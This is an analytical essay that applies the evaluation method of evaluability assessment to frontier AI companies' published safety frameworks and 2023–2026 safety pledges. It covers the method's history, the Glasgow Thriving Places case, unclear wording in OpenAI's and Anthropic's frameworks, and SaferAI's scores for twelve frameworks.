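# Evaluability assessment of AI companies' safety commitments

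## What have AI companies promised, and what would it mean to check?

An evaluability assessment is a study done before an evaluation to find out whether the evaluation could show if a program works and, if not, what would have to change. The method emerged in the 1970s around government social programs, where officials kept paying for evaluations that were inconclusive because nobody had settled what the program was for or kept the records that would show a result.

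Evaluability assessment can also be applied to AI companies' safety commitments. A commitment is a company's statement that it will or will not do something. The companies that matter most are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse, and in some circumstances to stop. For some of these promises, the first question should be whether they can be checked at all, because their wording or a lack of records makes it impossible to tell whether the company kept them.

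### What a safety framework contains

Most of the detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

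Three dangers appear in most of the frameworks: models that help someone build a biological weapon, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Meta's covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and Cohere's dealt with malware and discriminatory outputs. The rest of each framework sets out what the company will do about the dangers it lists.

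| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Frameworks that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of a dangerous ability at which it owes stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security for model weights | How it will stop thieves from copying the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
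| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests will avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees all this, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will change the policy | 12 |

METR recorded whether each company's policy contained a given element, not how strong the commitment was. It counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, for example, although the relevant passage introduces thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The two rows on halting, one for deployment and one for development, cover different sets of companies. Six of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both, and Cohere had neither. Companies revise these documents often,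 so a quotation is reliable only for the version it comes from. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

Thresholds matter because companies attach promises to them. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met, usually that a model has reached some capability. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises roughly that if a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could manage with the tools of 2021, it will not deploy the model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In practice, the company describes the worrying capability in advance and tests new models for it, and someone inside the company decides whether the results cross the threshold. If they do, the company adds safeguards before release, and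 if the safeguards fall short, it does not release the model.

Commitments that take effect only when AI reaches a specified threshold are attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the promise. An executive who thinks the threshold is decades away can sign without expecting to give anything up soon.

Companies have already had to act on conditions of this sort. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025). This precaution was probably sensible, but it complicates a checker's job, because such a threshold is naturally read as being about what the model can do, and the companies acted because they were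 unsure.

### From the White House to Buckingham Palace

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the Biden White House a list of voluntary commitments, the first joint promises to be widely noticed. These included testing models before release, partly with outside experts, sharing information about risks, protecting the weights of unreleased models, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. None of the commitments depended on what the tests found, and the companies had not said what they would do about a bad result.

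Two months later, in September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which made its commitments conditional. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a scale adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and tied each level to safeguards that had to be in place before the company went further. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024.

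In the same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, a practice of three companies became a common pledge. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. In a footnote they also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is in effect an evaluability requirement.

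Other parts of the Seoul text are looser. The signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company can keep that promise by explaining that no outsiders take part.

Publication is the easy part to check, because anyone can look for a framework on the company's website. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by the time of METR's comparison, which listed twelve frameworks, so at least eight signatories had none listed. Still, Bengio and colleagues found that the number of published frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

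The next joint pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, came out of a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. It followed a series of AI cybersecurity incidents and calls from developers to slow down. President Trump and six company leaders signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the six leaders: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frameworks, are not among the six companies.

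Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep the models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes whatever they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
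4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the whole arrangement and receive the reports.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard" to have somebody get into models this complex, which is in some tension with a pledge to have auditors do something close to that.

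The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies and a White House task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding, while Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. "Voluntary" seems more accurate, since LaCasse adds that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed a date.

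The Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December 2026, the day after the White House published those deadlines. They grew out of a September meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III hosted at a Scottish country house. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that convenes discussions of international affairs, worked out the text with participants in confidence. The ten principles include that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that people should remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and that caution at the frontier is common sense (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). Under the principles, developers should also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks" (ABC News, 2026, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). Another principle, that AI is an essential engine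 of human progress, is a belief, so no company could break it.

It is unclear who signed the principles. The announcement by Ditchley (2026) lists contributors, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but no signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. At a minimum, people from these companies helped to shape the principles, and OpenAI, through its executive George Osborne, publicly welcomed them. Ditchley adds that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

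The material under the headings is somewhat more concrete. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), relying on Politico, lists several "practical implications", including that anyone facing a high-stakes decision made with AI's help, in fields such as health, justice, education or security, should have a human to appeal to. An outsider could check whether such an appeal exists, but would usually be checking a hospital or a court rather than the company that built the model.

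### Compliance, adequacy and effectiveness

People who ask whether a company is living up to its safety promises may be asking whether the company did what it promised (compliance), whether the promise would be enough if kept (adequacy), or whether the promise reduced harm (effectiveness).

A company could keep the pledge to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 by signing a contract with an audit firm on the 30th, and anyone who saw the contract could confirm that it had complied. But compliance would not establish adequacy. Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, so a contract for work that starts in 2028 would seem to satisfy the pledge. The auditor's task, in the words that Free Press Journal quotes, is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report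 that a weak control works as designed. The audit would then itself be a check on compliance, and a clean report would not show whether the controls are adequate.

Effectiveness is even harder to check. To show that the audit reduced harm, someone would need to estimate which faults the company would have left unfixed without it, and which of those would have hurt anybody. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that the audit worked, because such disasters are rare anyway.

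A company can also break a promise and still improve safety. Suppose it hires its auditor three weeks late, which breaks its commitment. If the auditor then finds a flaw in the company's monitoring and the company fixes it, the late audit has done more good than an on-time audit that nobody acted on.

There is little evidence across the field on how well safety measures work. Bengio and colleagues call it "often uncertain" how well current measures prevent harm, and they report tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. The exact rate will have changed since those 2025 results, but a company could have complied fully with its framework that year, applying every safeguard in it, and still released models whose safeguards a patient attacker could get past.

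### Why evaluability comes first

All three questions assume that somebody could find out the answer. A sentence in Amazon's framework shows how easily that assumption fails. It says that when evaluations show a model has crossed one of the company's critical thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". Amazon would keep this commitment if the team added a single filter and thought that appropriate, and it would also keep it if the team added ten. Other passages commit Amazon to more, including conditions for halting deployment, but on this sentence alone almost nothing short of total inaction would count as a breach. That leaves no basis for critics to accuse Amazon of breaking the commitment, or for Amazon to take credit for keeping it.

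A commitment is verifiable when some observation would show a breach and some identifiable party could make that observation. A promise can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, if a company promises to form an internal safety team by 31 December, someone with access could see whether it did, but if no outsider is allowed to check, the public has only the company's word for it.

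There are reasonable arguments for loose wording. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework on the ground that risk assessment for frontier AI is a young practice and needs flexibility, and a precise promise about a badly understood danger may indeed be wrong. A vague promise might also improve conduct inside a company in ways outsiders can't see, though that claim needs evidence. Thesis9 adds that public principles give campaigners, journalists and regulators something to point to, but this only helps if the text is definite enough for them to show where a company's conduct falls short of it.

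A commitment is ready to be evaluated if it meets three conditions. Its goals must be clear enough that two careful readers would agree on what the company has promised to do, by when, and what would count as falling short. It must have a plausible theory of change, which is the chain of steps and assumptions by which keeping the promise is supposed to make harm less likely. And the data must be available, meaning that the records needed to evaluate the commitment exist and an evaluator independent of the company can get them.

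## How does an evaluability assessment work?

The method behind these conditions began with Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington. After repeated studies of federal social programs found no effect, they came to think that many had never been fit to evaluate. *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices* (Leviton, Khan and colleagues, 2010) describes programs with unrealistic goals and no clear logic, whose decision makers disagreed about which outcomes mattered. When such a program shows no effect, nobody learns much, because the idea may have been bad or the staff may never have carried it out.

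The Urban Institute group's 1974 article, *Program Management and the Federal Evaluator*, lists what officials should settle before they pay for an evaluation. They should have defined the problem and the program, specified the expected results clearly enough to measure, and made the assumptions that lead from money to activity to impact clear enough to test. The managers should also be able and willing to act on the findings. Wholey turned this into an eight-step procedure in the Urban Institute's book *Evaluation* (1979) and cut it to six steps in 2004 (Boodhoo and Louw-Potgieter, 2020, *Evaluability perspectives*).

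Wholey also tried the method out as a senior evaluation official under President Carter at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which promoted the assessments as a way to spend the 1% of program funds set aside for evaluation. Leviton and colleagues count more than 50 assessments in the late 1970s and 1980s, 33 of them between 1980 and 1985. Then Wholey left government, and they count eight from 1986 to 2000. The method's use probably depended more on having a sponsor with a budget than on having a better manual. It came back when US law began to require agencies to measure their performance, and aid agencies took it up from about 2000.

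### Wholey's six steps

1. Involve the people who would use an evaluation. The assessor meets the program's manager, its funder and the officials who oversee it, secures their cooperation and agrees with them on what the assessment will cover.
2. Clarify the intended program. The assessor reads the program's documents, interviews the people with a stake in it, and draws a logic model, which is a diagram that runs from resources through activities to short-term and long-term results. They correct the diagram until they agree that it shows what they meant.
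3. Explore the program's reality. The assessor watches the program at work, talks to a few of its staff or clients, and redraws the diagram to fit.
4. Agree on changes to activities or goals. If the activities are too weak to produce the results, the managers can strengthen the activities or settle for less. This step produces a list of revisions.
5. Explore designs for an evaluation. The assessor sets out which questions a study could answer and how, and criticizes the data that the program collects now or might collect later.
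6. Agree on priorities and uses. The people from the first step choose the questions that matter most to them and commit themselves to some use of the answers.

The assessor then writes a report on whether the program could plausibly reach its goals, what needs work, and whether a full evaluation is feasible. Leviton and colleagues point out that the steps are less orderly in practice, since the assessor tends to go back to the documents and the diagram after each round of interviews.

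Plausibility analysis can be regarded as the core of the method. The assessor judges whether the program could achieve its intended results given its time and money, how its staff carry it out, and the setting it works in. This judgment draws on published research, managers' experience, reviews of similar programs and common sense. Finding a program plausible requires much less evidence than showing that it works, so a plausible program can still fail.

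A smaller benefit of the assessment is a dated record of the goals and measures that the people running the program agreed to. After a disappointing evaluation, they often complain that the evaluator misunderstood what they were trying to do. That complaint is harder to make when the evaluator has the record.

Leviton and colleagues describe an assessment that four public health students did as a classroom assignment. The pilot program they assessed taught elementary school children what the organs of the body do, on the assumption that the children would then live more healthily. The students read the documents and interviewed the manager, the funder and school staff. The manager saw the program as health education, the teachers as help with the science curriculum, and the funder as good public relations. None of them changed their view when the students pointed out the disagreement, so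 the students drew a logic model that included all three aims. They then watched the program and concluded that the exhibits might help with the science curriculum and public relations but could not plausibly change how the children lived. They recommended ways to strengthen the program and some data that would be cheap to collect. A full evaluation of the children's health would have cost far more and would almost certainly have found no effect.

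### Checklists and scores

Aid agencies have many projects to compare, and most of the agencies using the method turned it into checklists. Rick Davies, an independent consultant, drew their guidance together in a review for Britain's Department for International Development, DFID (2013). He concluded that an assessor should examine three things:

- Evaluability in principle: whether the project's design, including its theory of change, is clear and plausible enough to test.
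- Evaluability in practice: whether the relevant data exist, and whether the project has systems that can deliver them.
- Usefulness: whether anyone wants the evaluation, what they want to know, and whether the timing, budget and access would allow it.

Davies lists questions for the assessor under each heading, such as whether different observers using the same indicator would find the same thing, whether there is data from before the project began, whether the project's documents describe its theory of change in the same way, and whether the people in charge could cope with a negative finding. Davies also distinguishes an evaluable theory of change from a good one, because a theory can be clear, plausible and easy to test but still turn out to be wrong when tested.

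Some agencies add up the answers. In the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Evaluability Assessment Template*, which Davies attributes to Charlotte Gunnarsson and dates to 2012, a manager marks each item yes or no and works out the percentages. The table applies the template's five design items to an imaginary project. "SMART" indicators are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.

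| Design item | Imaginary project |
|---|---|
| Justification for the project | Yes |
| Clear, realistic objectives that everyone understands in the same way | No |
| SMART performance indicators | No |
| Indicators that somebody monitors | No |
| A plan flexible enough to respond to outside events | Yes |
| Result | 40% yes, 60% no |

If more than 50% of the answers are yes, the project can go ahead. If between 50% and 80% are no, as here, the manager should modify it, and if more than 80% are no, the manager should stop it. With only five items, however, four noes come to exactly 80%, which the template doesn't cover, and the manager is told to stop a project only if all five answers are no.

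The list for data has a worse problem. It has twelve items, mostly kinds of document, and the evaluation can go ahead if the project has more than half of them. A project with a program document, minutes, studies, presentations, mission reports, an agreement and financial records would pass with seven, but without baseline data or progress reports, an evaluator could not tell what had changed.

A simple total is flawed because it gives every item the same weight. The International Labour Organization weights the six parts of its own checklist differently, and DFID recommends that anyone who adds up scores should state and explain the weights. Davies opposes fixed cut-offs unless there are very good grounds for them. He would rather treat the total as an index of how difficult an evaluation is likely to be, and leave the project's managers or the evaluators to explain how they would deal with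 the difficulties. That seems right, because a single serious gap can make an evaluation impossible, however well the project scores on other items.

### What an assessor can recommend

The most welcome recommendation is to evaluate now. Leviton and colleagues give the example of New York City's rules for day care centers, meant to prevent childhood obesity. Children over a year old must have at least 60 minutes of physical activity a day and may watch at most 60 minutes of television. Centers may not serve sugary drinks. The rules were ready for an evaluation because they affect about 300,000 children, few other places had similar rules, and they could plausibly change what children eat and do. They are also a good model of a checkable commitment, because they set numerical requirements and city inspectors visit the centers to check compliance.

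The school program about organs needed the opposite advice, to redesign first. No data would have helped while its activities could not produce the intended result.

An assessor may also find that the design is sound but the records are missing, and advise collecting data first. Missing data is common. BetterEvaluation's online guide *Evaluability assessment* describes a study from 2000 in which consultants assessed 28 human rights and governance projects funded by Sweden's aid agency. The most frequent problem was unavailable data, ahead of unclear purposes and the difficulty of attributing results to the project.

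Assessors may also advise against an evaluation. DFID cites a program for small businesses in Brazil, funded by the US aid agency, where the assessors concluded that the planned impact evaluation was not feasible, and it did not go ahead. The firm that did the assessment also held the contract for the evaluation. Davies notes that it could be candid because the contract covered other projects too. Most firms in that position would lose work by giving such advice, which is one reason he thinks the assessor should ideally be neither the project's manager nor the future evaluator.

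### A worked case: Thriving Places in Glasgow

Assessors can also recommend a different evaluation from the one the program's managers had planned, as happened with Thriving Places, a ten-year effort to improve life in the most persistently deprived parts of Glasgow. Brunner, Craig and Watson (2019) describe their assessment of it in *Evaluability assessment*. The city's public services and their partners had picked nine areas of about 10,000 people each and had started work in three. The only money specifically for the program in 2015–16 was £35,000 per area, or about £3.50 per resident, to employ someone who would connect local groups. The housing, health, police and other services were supposed to work together differently and direct more of their existing budgets to these places. The intended outcomes included communities that were "stable, thriving and growing", but nobody had written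 down a clear theory of change.

The researchers first read the policy documents and drafted one themselves. They then discussed the draft in two half-day workshops, one for 7 officers with a strategic role and one for 13 who did the work locally, in case the two groups had different ideas of what the program was for. The groups agreed on most of it, so the researchers brought them together for the next workshop. Some of the remaining disagreements were about wording, such as whether services should respond to "community needs" or to "community-defined priorities". An evaluator would have had to look for different things depending on the phrase, because the first would have let officials decide what an area needed, while the second would have left it to the residents. The officers settled on "community-defined needs and priorities".

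Next the researchers asked for examples of what the program did in practice. The officers listed 16 activities, from adult learning to a "talking garden", and the researchers matched each to the program's principles and outcomes. All but one of the principles had at least one matching activity.

The main difficulty was the data. The managers had planned to track the program through statistics the city already collected, but the researchers doubted that these would show any effect. Suppose one resident in twenty takes part and each gains ten points on a hundred-point scale of well-being. The average for the whole area would rise by only half a point, which an ordinary survey could not distinguish from chance. For its effect to show up in the data, Thriving Places would have needed bigger improvements than those of the New Deal for Communities, an English program with far more money. Running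 more surveys would not have been worth the cost.

So Brunner and colleagues recommended that the partnership keep its statistics for context and focus its evaluation on case studies of selected activities across the three areas. Senior managers were so unhappy with this that the researchers had to hold an emergency meeting with them. By the end, the officers supported the idea, and some were already using the diagram to plan their work.

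Little happened after that. When the researchers interviewed eight participants in late 2016, several did not know whether anyone had approved the recommendation, and neither strategic officer thought it was their job to carry it out. Residents had not taken part in the workshops, although the program was supposed to give them more say. The assessment took each officer about seven and a half hours over six months and produced an agreed theory of change and a sensible plan, but it did not ensure that anyone would act on them.

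### Does the method help?

There is little evidence that evaluability assessments improve project designs. DFID found only one organization with long experience of the method that had studied its own results, the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank assessed the designs of all the projects it approved in three years, and the effect on quality seems to have been limited at best. Projects from the second round were somewhat better than those from 2001, but those from 2009 were worse than those from 2001 on eight of nine dimensions. The bank was approving about twice as many projects by then, so the designs might have been even worse without the assessments, but there was no comparison group to test this.

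Davies replies that the method is cheap. The desk studies that DFID's Evaluation Department commissioned cost about £4,000 on average, and an assessment for UNICEF in Tanzania, with two weeks of fieldwork, cost $14,766. An assessment that costs a tenth as much as the evaluation pays for itself if it makes the evaluation a tenth more valuable. This holds only if the evaluation is worth roughly what it costs and somebody goes on to do it.

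Often, no evaluation follows the assessment. Debra Rog, one of Leviton's co-authors, reviewed the early federal assessments and found that few led to an evaluation. Sometimes that was a success, because the assessment had exposed a hopeless program or started an honest conversation about it. In other cases, officials learned that their program was plausible and decided that this was good enough. Leviton and colleagues call this an undesirable use of the method, since an assessment doesn't rigorously test results, but they accept that it may have to do when money is short. They are probably too forgiving, because people can easily mistake a plausible program for an effective one, especially when they want it to be effective.

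The Scottish record is more encouraging. What Works Scotland's *Evaluability Assessment* (2018) lists fifteen assessments, on subjects from free school meals to the boxes of supplies Scotland gives to newborn babies, and reports that several led to evaluations. It advises doing an assessment only if the people involved are committed to acting on the recommendations, whatever they are. Otherwise the assessment may become "window dressing", or a way to put off a decision.

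Another complaint is that evaluators do not agree on what makes a program evaluable. Boodhoo and Louw-Potgieter asked evaluators in the United States, Britain, Brazil and South Africa to sort 19 criteria into five categories, from not at all important to essential. They looked for similar patterns in 229 valid responses and identified four distinct views of evaluability. Most of the evaluators gave most weight to either the program's theory or the use people would make of the findings. The analysis may understate the disagreement, because the researchers dropped at least 56 people whose answers did not fit a single pattern well. Evaluators who rank the criteria differently could still reach the same verdict on a particular program, but the study did not test this.

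Assessors also have no settled standard for how much evidence is enough to meet a criterion. DFID quotes a team who searched the literature for a threshold and found that nobody had proposed one. Two assessors can therefore mark the same document differently.

Agencies have found some ways to narrow the gap. The consultants who assessed the Swedish projects broke each criterion into smaller questions, which helped keep their scores consistent, according to BetterEvaluation. The Inter-American Development Bank once gave its assessors a worked example for each point on a three-point scale. Its *Evaluability Scoring Sheet* is meant for a panel or a group of peers rather than one person. Measures like these make assessors more consistent, but a panel can still agree on the wrong mark. Publishing the reasons for each mark helps more, because outsiders can then dispute them.

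Heidi Monk, who wrote guidance for Canada's development research agency, raises the more basic objection that an evaluation does not always need a clear theory, good indicators or baseline data. In a goal-free evaluation, for example, the evaluator looks for whatever effects a program has had, regardless of its stated goals. Davies accepts this point and gives it as one reason to treat scores as a measure of difficulty. The objection has less force for promises, though. An evaluator can study what a company's safety work achieved without reading its promises, but must know what the company promised to determine whether it kept its word.

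### From public programs to company promises

Most of the assessments in DFID's review were of single projects. Others covered country strategies, partnerships, whole areas of policy and the implementation of a law. The review does not list voluntary pledges by companies, but some of the cases are fairly similar. No one could order the agencies in Thriving Places to cooperate, for example, and they had made broad public commitments that each area was free to interpret.

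In some ways company pledges suit the method well. Wholey designed it for programs with vague goals. Davies's review lists "grant goals", presumably goals written to win the grant, among the reasons that evaluations of his early programs failed. Companies have a similar motive to write pledges that sound good to governments and customers. Pledges are also usually short and public, so an assessor can do much of the work at a desk. The Inter-American Development Bank's desk reviews took about two days each, and DFID's took five.

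BetterEvaluation advises against a formal assessment when a design is obviously impossible to evaluate, because the effort should go into fixing the design. Amazon's promise of "appropriate" safeguards roughly fits that description.

The parts of the method that depend on a sponsor fit AI companies less well. The US government could withhold money from a program whose managers would not clarify its goals, and the Glasgow partnership had invited the researchers. A company that has made a voluntary safety commitment has no funder to satisfy and, in most cases, no reason to invite an assessor.

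Step four is the most awkward to apply to company pledges. When the managers of a public program find that their goals are out of reach, they can agree with the funder to lower them, which makes the program easier to evaluate. A company that lowers its goals also makes its pledge easier to check, but it does so by promising the public less, without the public's agreement. An assessor should therefore judge the published text as it stands and list any proposed changes separately, noting whether each would strengthen or weaken the pledge.

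The assessor also has to decide whether the evaluation would test compliance, adequacy or effectiveness. Wholey's method is mostly about effectiveness, so the checklists include many items on baselines and control groups. Checking compliance usually requires much less, as with the pledge to hire an auditor by 31 December. A single overall mark would therefore be misleading, and it is better to assess each commitment separately on all three.

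Judging a framework clause by clause can miss gaps between the clauses. Vaessen, in *Evaluability and why it is Important for Evaluators and Non-Evaluators*, points out that the merit of a strategy is not simply the sum of the merits of its projects. Likewise, a company could make checkable promises to test its models, report the results to its board and delay a risky release, but the framework would still have a gap if nothing obliged the board to read the results before the release.

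### What has to change for AI

In a public program, the agency that pays for the evaluation can usually get the records. With AI, the company that made the commitment owns nearly all the data. It runs the tests, stores the results and decides what to publish. An assessor therefore needs to ask who may see the data, as well as Davies's question of whether the data exist. In a comment on Vaessen's article, Davies divides the question of stakeholders into demand (who wants an evaluation and what they hope or fear from it) and supply (whom the evaluators will be able to reach). For AI companies, the demand comes mostly from governments, customers and the public, while the people evaluators need to reach work inside the company. An assessor should mark a commitment as evaluable in practice only for a named kind of evaluator, such as a regulator with legal powers or a member of the public using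 only information available online.

The company may also resist. Davies suspects that development agencies have neglected the method partly because they fear a challenge to designs already approved, and AI companies, unlike those agencies, also have competitors and shareholders to worry about. An assessor of an AI company therefore cannot make Wholey's first step, winning the cooperation of the people in charge, a condition for starting. The assessor should begin with public documents, reconstruct the theory of change from them, and then invite the company to correct it. If the company declines, the assessment can go ahead, noting what information is missing. Some apparent resistance will have good reasons, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or of how a company guards its weights, could itself do harm. In those cases the evaluator needs confidential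 access, and the assessor should record whether any outsider has it.

The third difficulty is that many of the promises are about events that have not happened. Wholey's assessor could watch a program at work, but nobody can watch a company respond to a capability threshold that no model has reached. Until the condition is met, an if-then commitment has been neither kept nor broken, and it would be wrong to count the time before then as compliance.

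A promise can be assessed before its condition is met, just as some agencies assess projects before they begin. Evaluators at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, quoted by DFID, prefer this early assessment. They argue that an assessment just before an evaluation may save the evaluator some wasted effort but comes too late to change anything. For a promise whose condition has not yet been met, the assessor can ask how anyone would know that it had been met, who would decide, how quickly the company would have to act, and what record it would leave. The assessor could also give two members of the responsible team the same invented test results and see whether they agree that the model has crossed the threshold. If they disagree, the promise is not ready, and the company has learned this before a real decision depends on it.

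An assessor should examine the condition that triggers a commitment as closely as the promised action. A company that has promised to halt development when a model becomes too dangerous usually also designs the test for danger, chooses when to run it and interprets the result. It could test late or badly and so avoid the halt without breaking its promise.

Finally, companies keep revising their frameworks, so an assessment applies to only one version. The company has to keep its test results and the reasons for each decision with the version in force at the time. Otherwise, an evaluator a year later may find a clear promise and a full set of records, but from different versions of the framework.

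## Do the commitments say clearly what will be done?

Clear goals are the easiest condition to test, because the assessor needs only the published text and a second reader. If the two readers disagree about what a company has promised, no data can show whether it kept the promise.

### Six ways to be unclear

A commitment can be unclear in at least six ways. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

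| Problem | Example | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | OpenAI: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | How much risk may remain |
| Discretionary language | Anthropic: "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Whether it would pause |
| No deadline | Anthropic: "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | When the practice has to exist |
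| No named decision-maker | Anthropic: a model is highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" | Who reaches the conclusion |
| Standard set relative to competitors | OpenAI: safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" | How protective that is |
| Safeguard to be specified later | OpenAI: "Until we have specified safeguards and security controls", halt development | What would let development resume |

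OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but the word "sufficiently" is unclear. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the framework sets no limit on the chance of severe harm that the group may accept. One member could accept a chance of one in a hundred and another only one in a million, and both judgments would be consistent with the framework.

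Anthropic's sentence about pausing is a slightly unfair example. It comes just before a list of actual commitments and clarifies that the company may also pause in other circumstances. It doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, so an assessor should not count it as a promise, but a journalist could easily report it as one.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether a model is "highly capable". If it decides that a model is, and has also cut important material from the public version of a risk report (its periodic account of how much risk its models pose), an outside organization must review the full report. Anthropic does specify who can judge that the cuts are important: its Responsible Scaling Officer, its chief executive, its board, or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The decision about the model may fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer,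 who makes "judgment calls" on how to interpret the policy.

OpenAI promises that if it lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, it will still be more protective than that competitor. To check this, an evaluator would have to know how well both companies' safeguards work. If the competitor had almost none, OpenAI could keep this part of the promise with very weak safeguards. Other parts of the clause are firmer. For example, OpenAI must also announce the change, which anyone can check.

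Leaving the details for later does less damage when the company commits to what it will do in the meantime. OpenAI has not specified what safeguards a model with "Critical" abilities, its highest level, would need, but it promises to halt development until it has. If development continued before then, anyone who learned of it would know that OpenAI had broken its promise. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard, and it decides how demanding that standard is.

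Both documents are specific in places. For instance, Anthropic promises to produce a risk report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, which leaves readers little room to disagree about what it will do.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how common these problems are. The researchers, from the organization SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate scores. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into four groups of equal weight:

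- Risk identification covers how the company finds out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures risk.
- Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it checks them.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who advises and who audits.

The researchers gave a framework 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment and 100% only for exemplary treatment. They gave less credit to a company that said it "may consider" a step than to one that promised to take it. For each score, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

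| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
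| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

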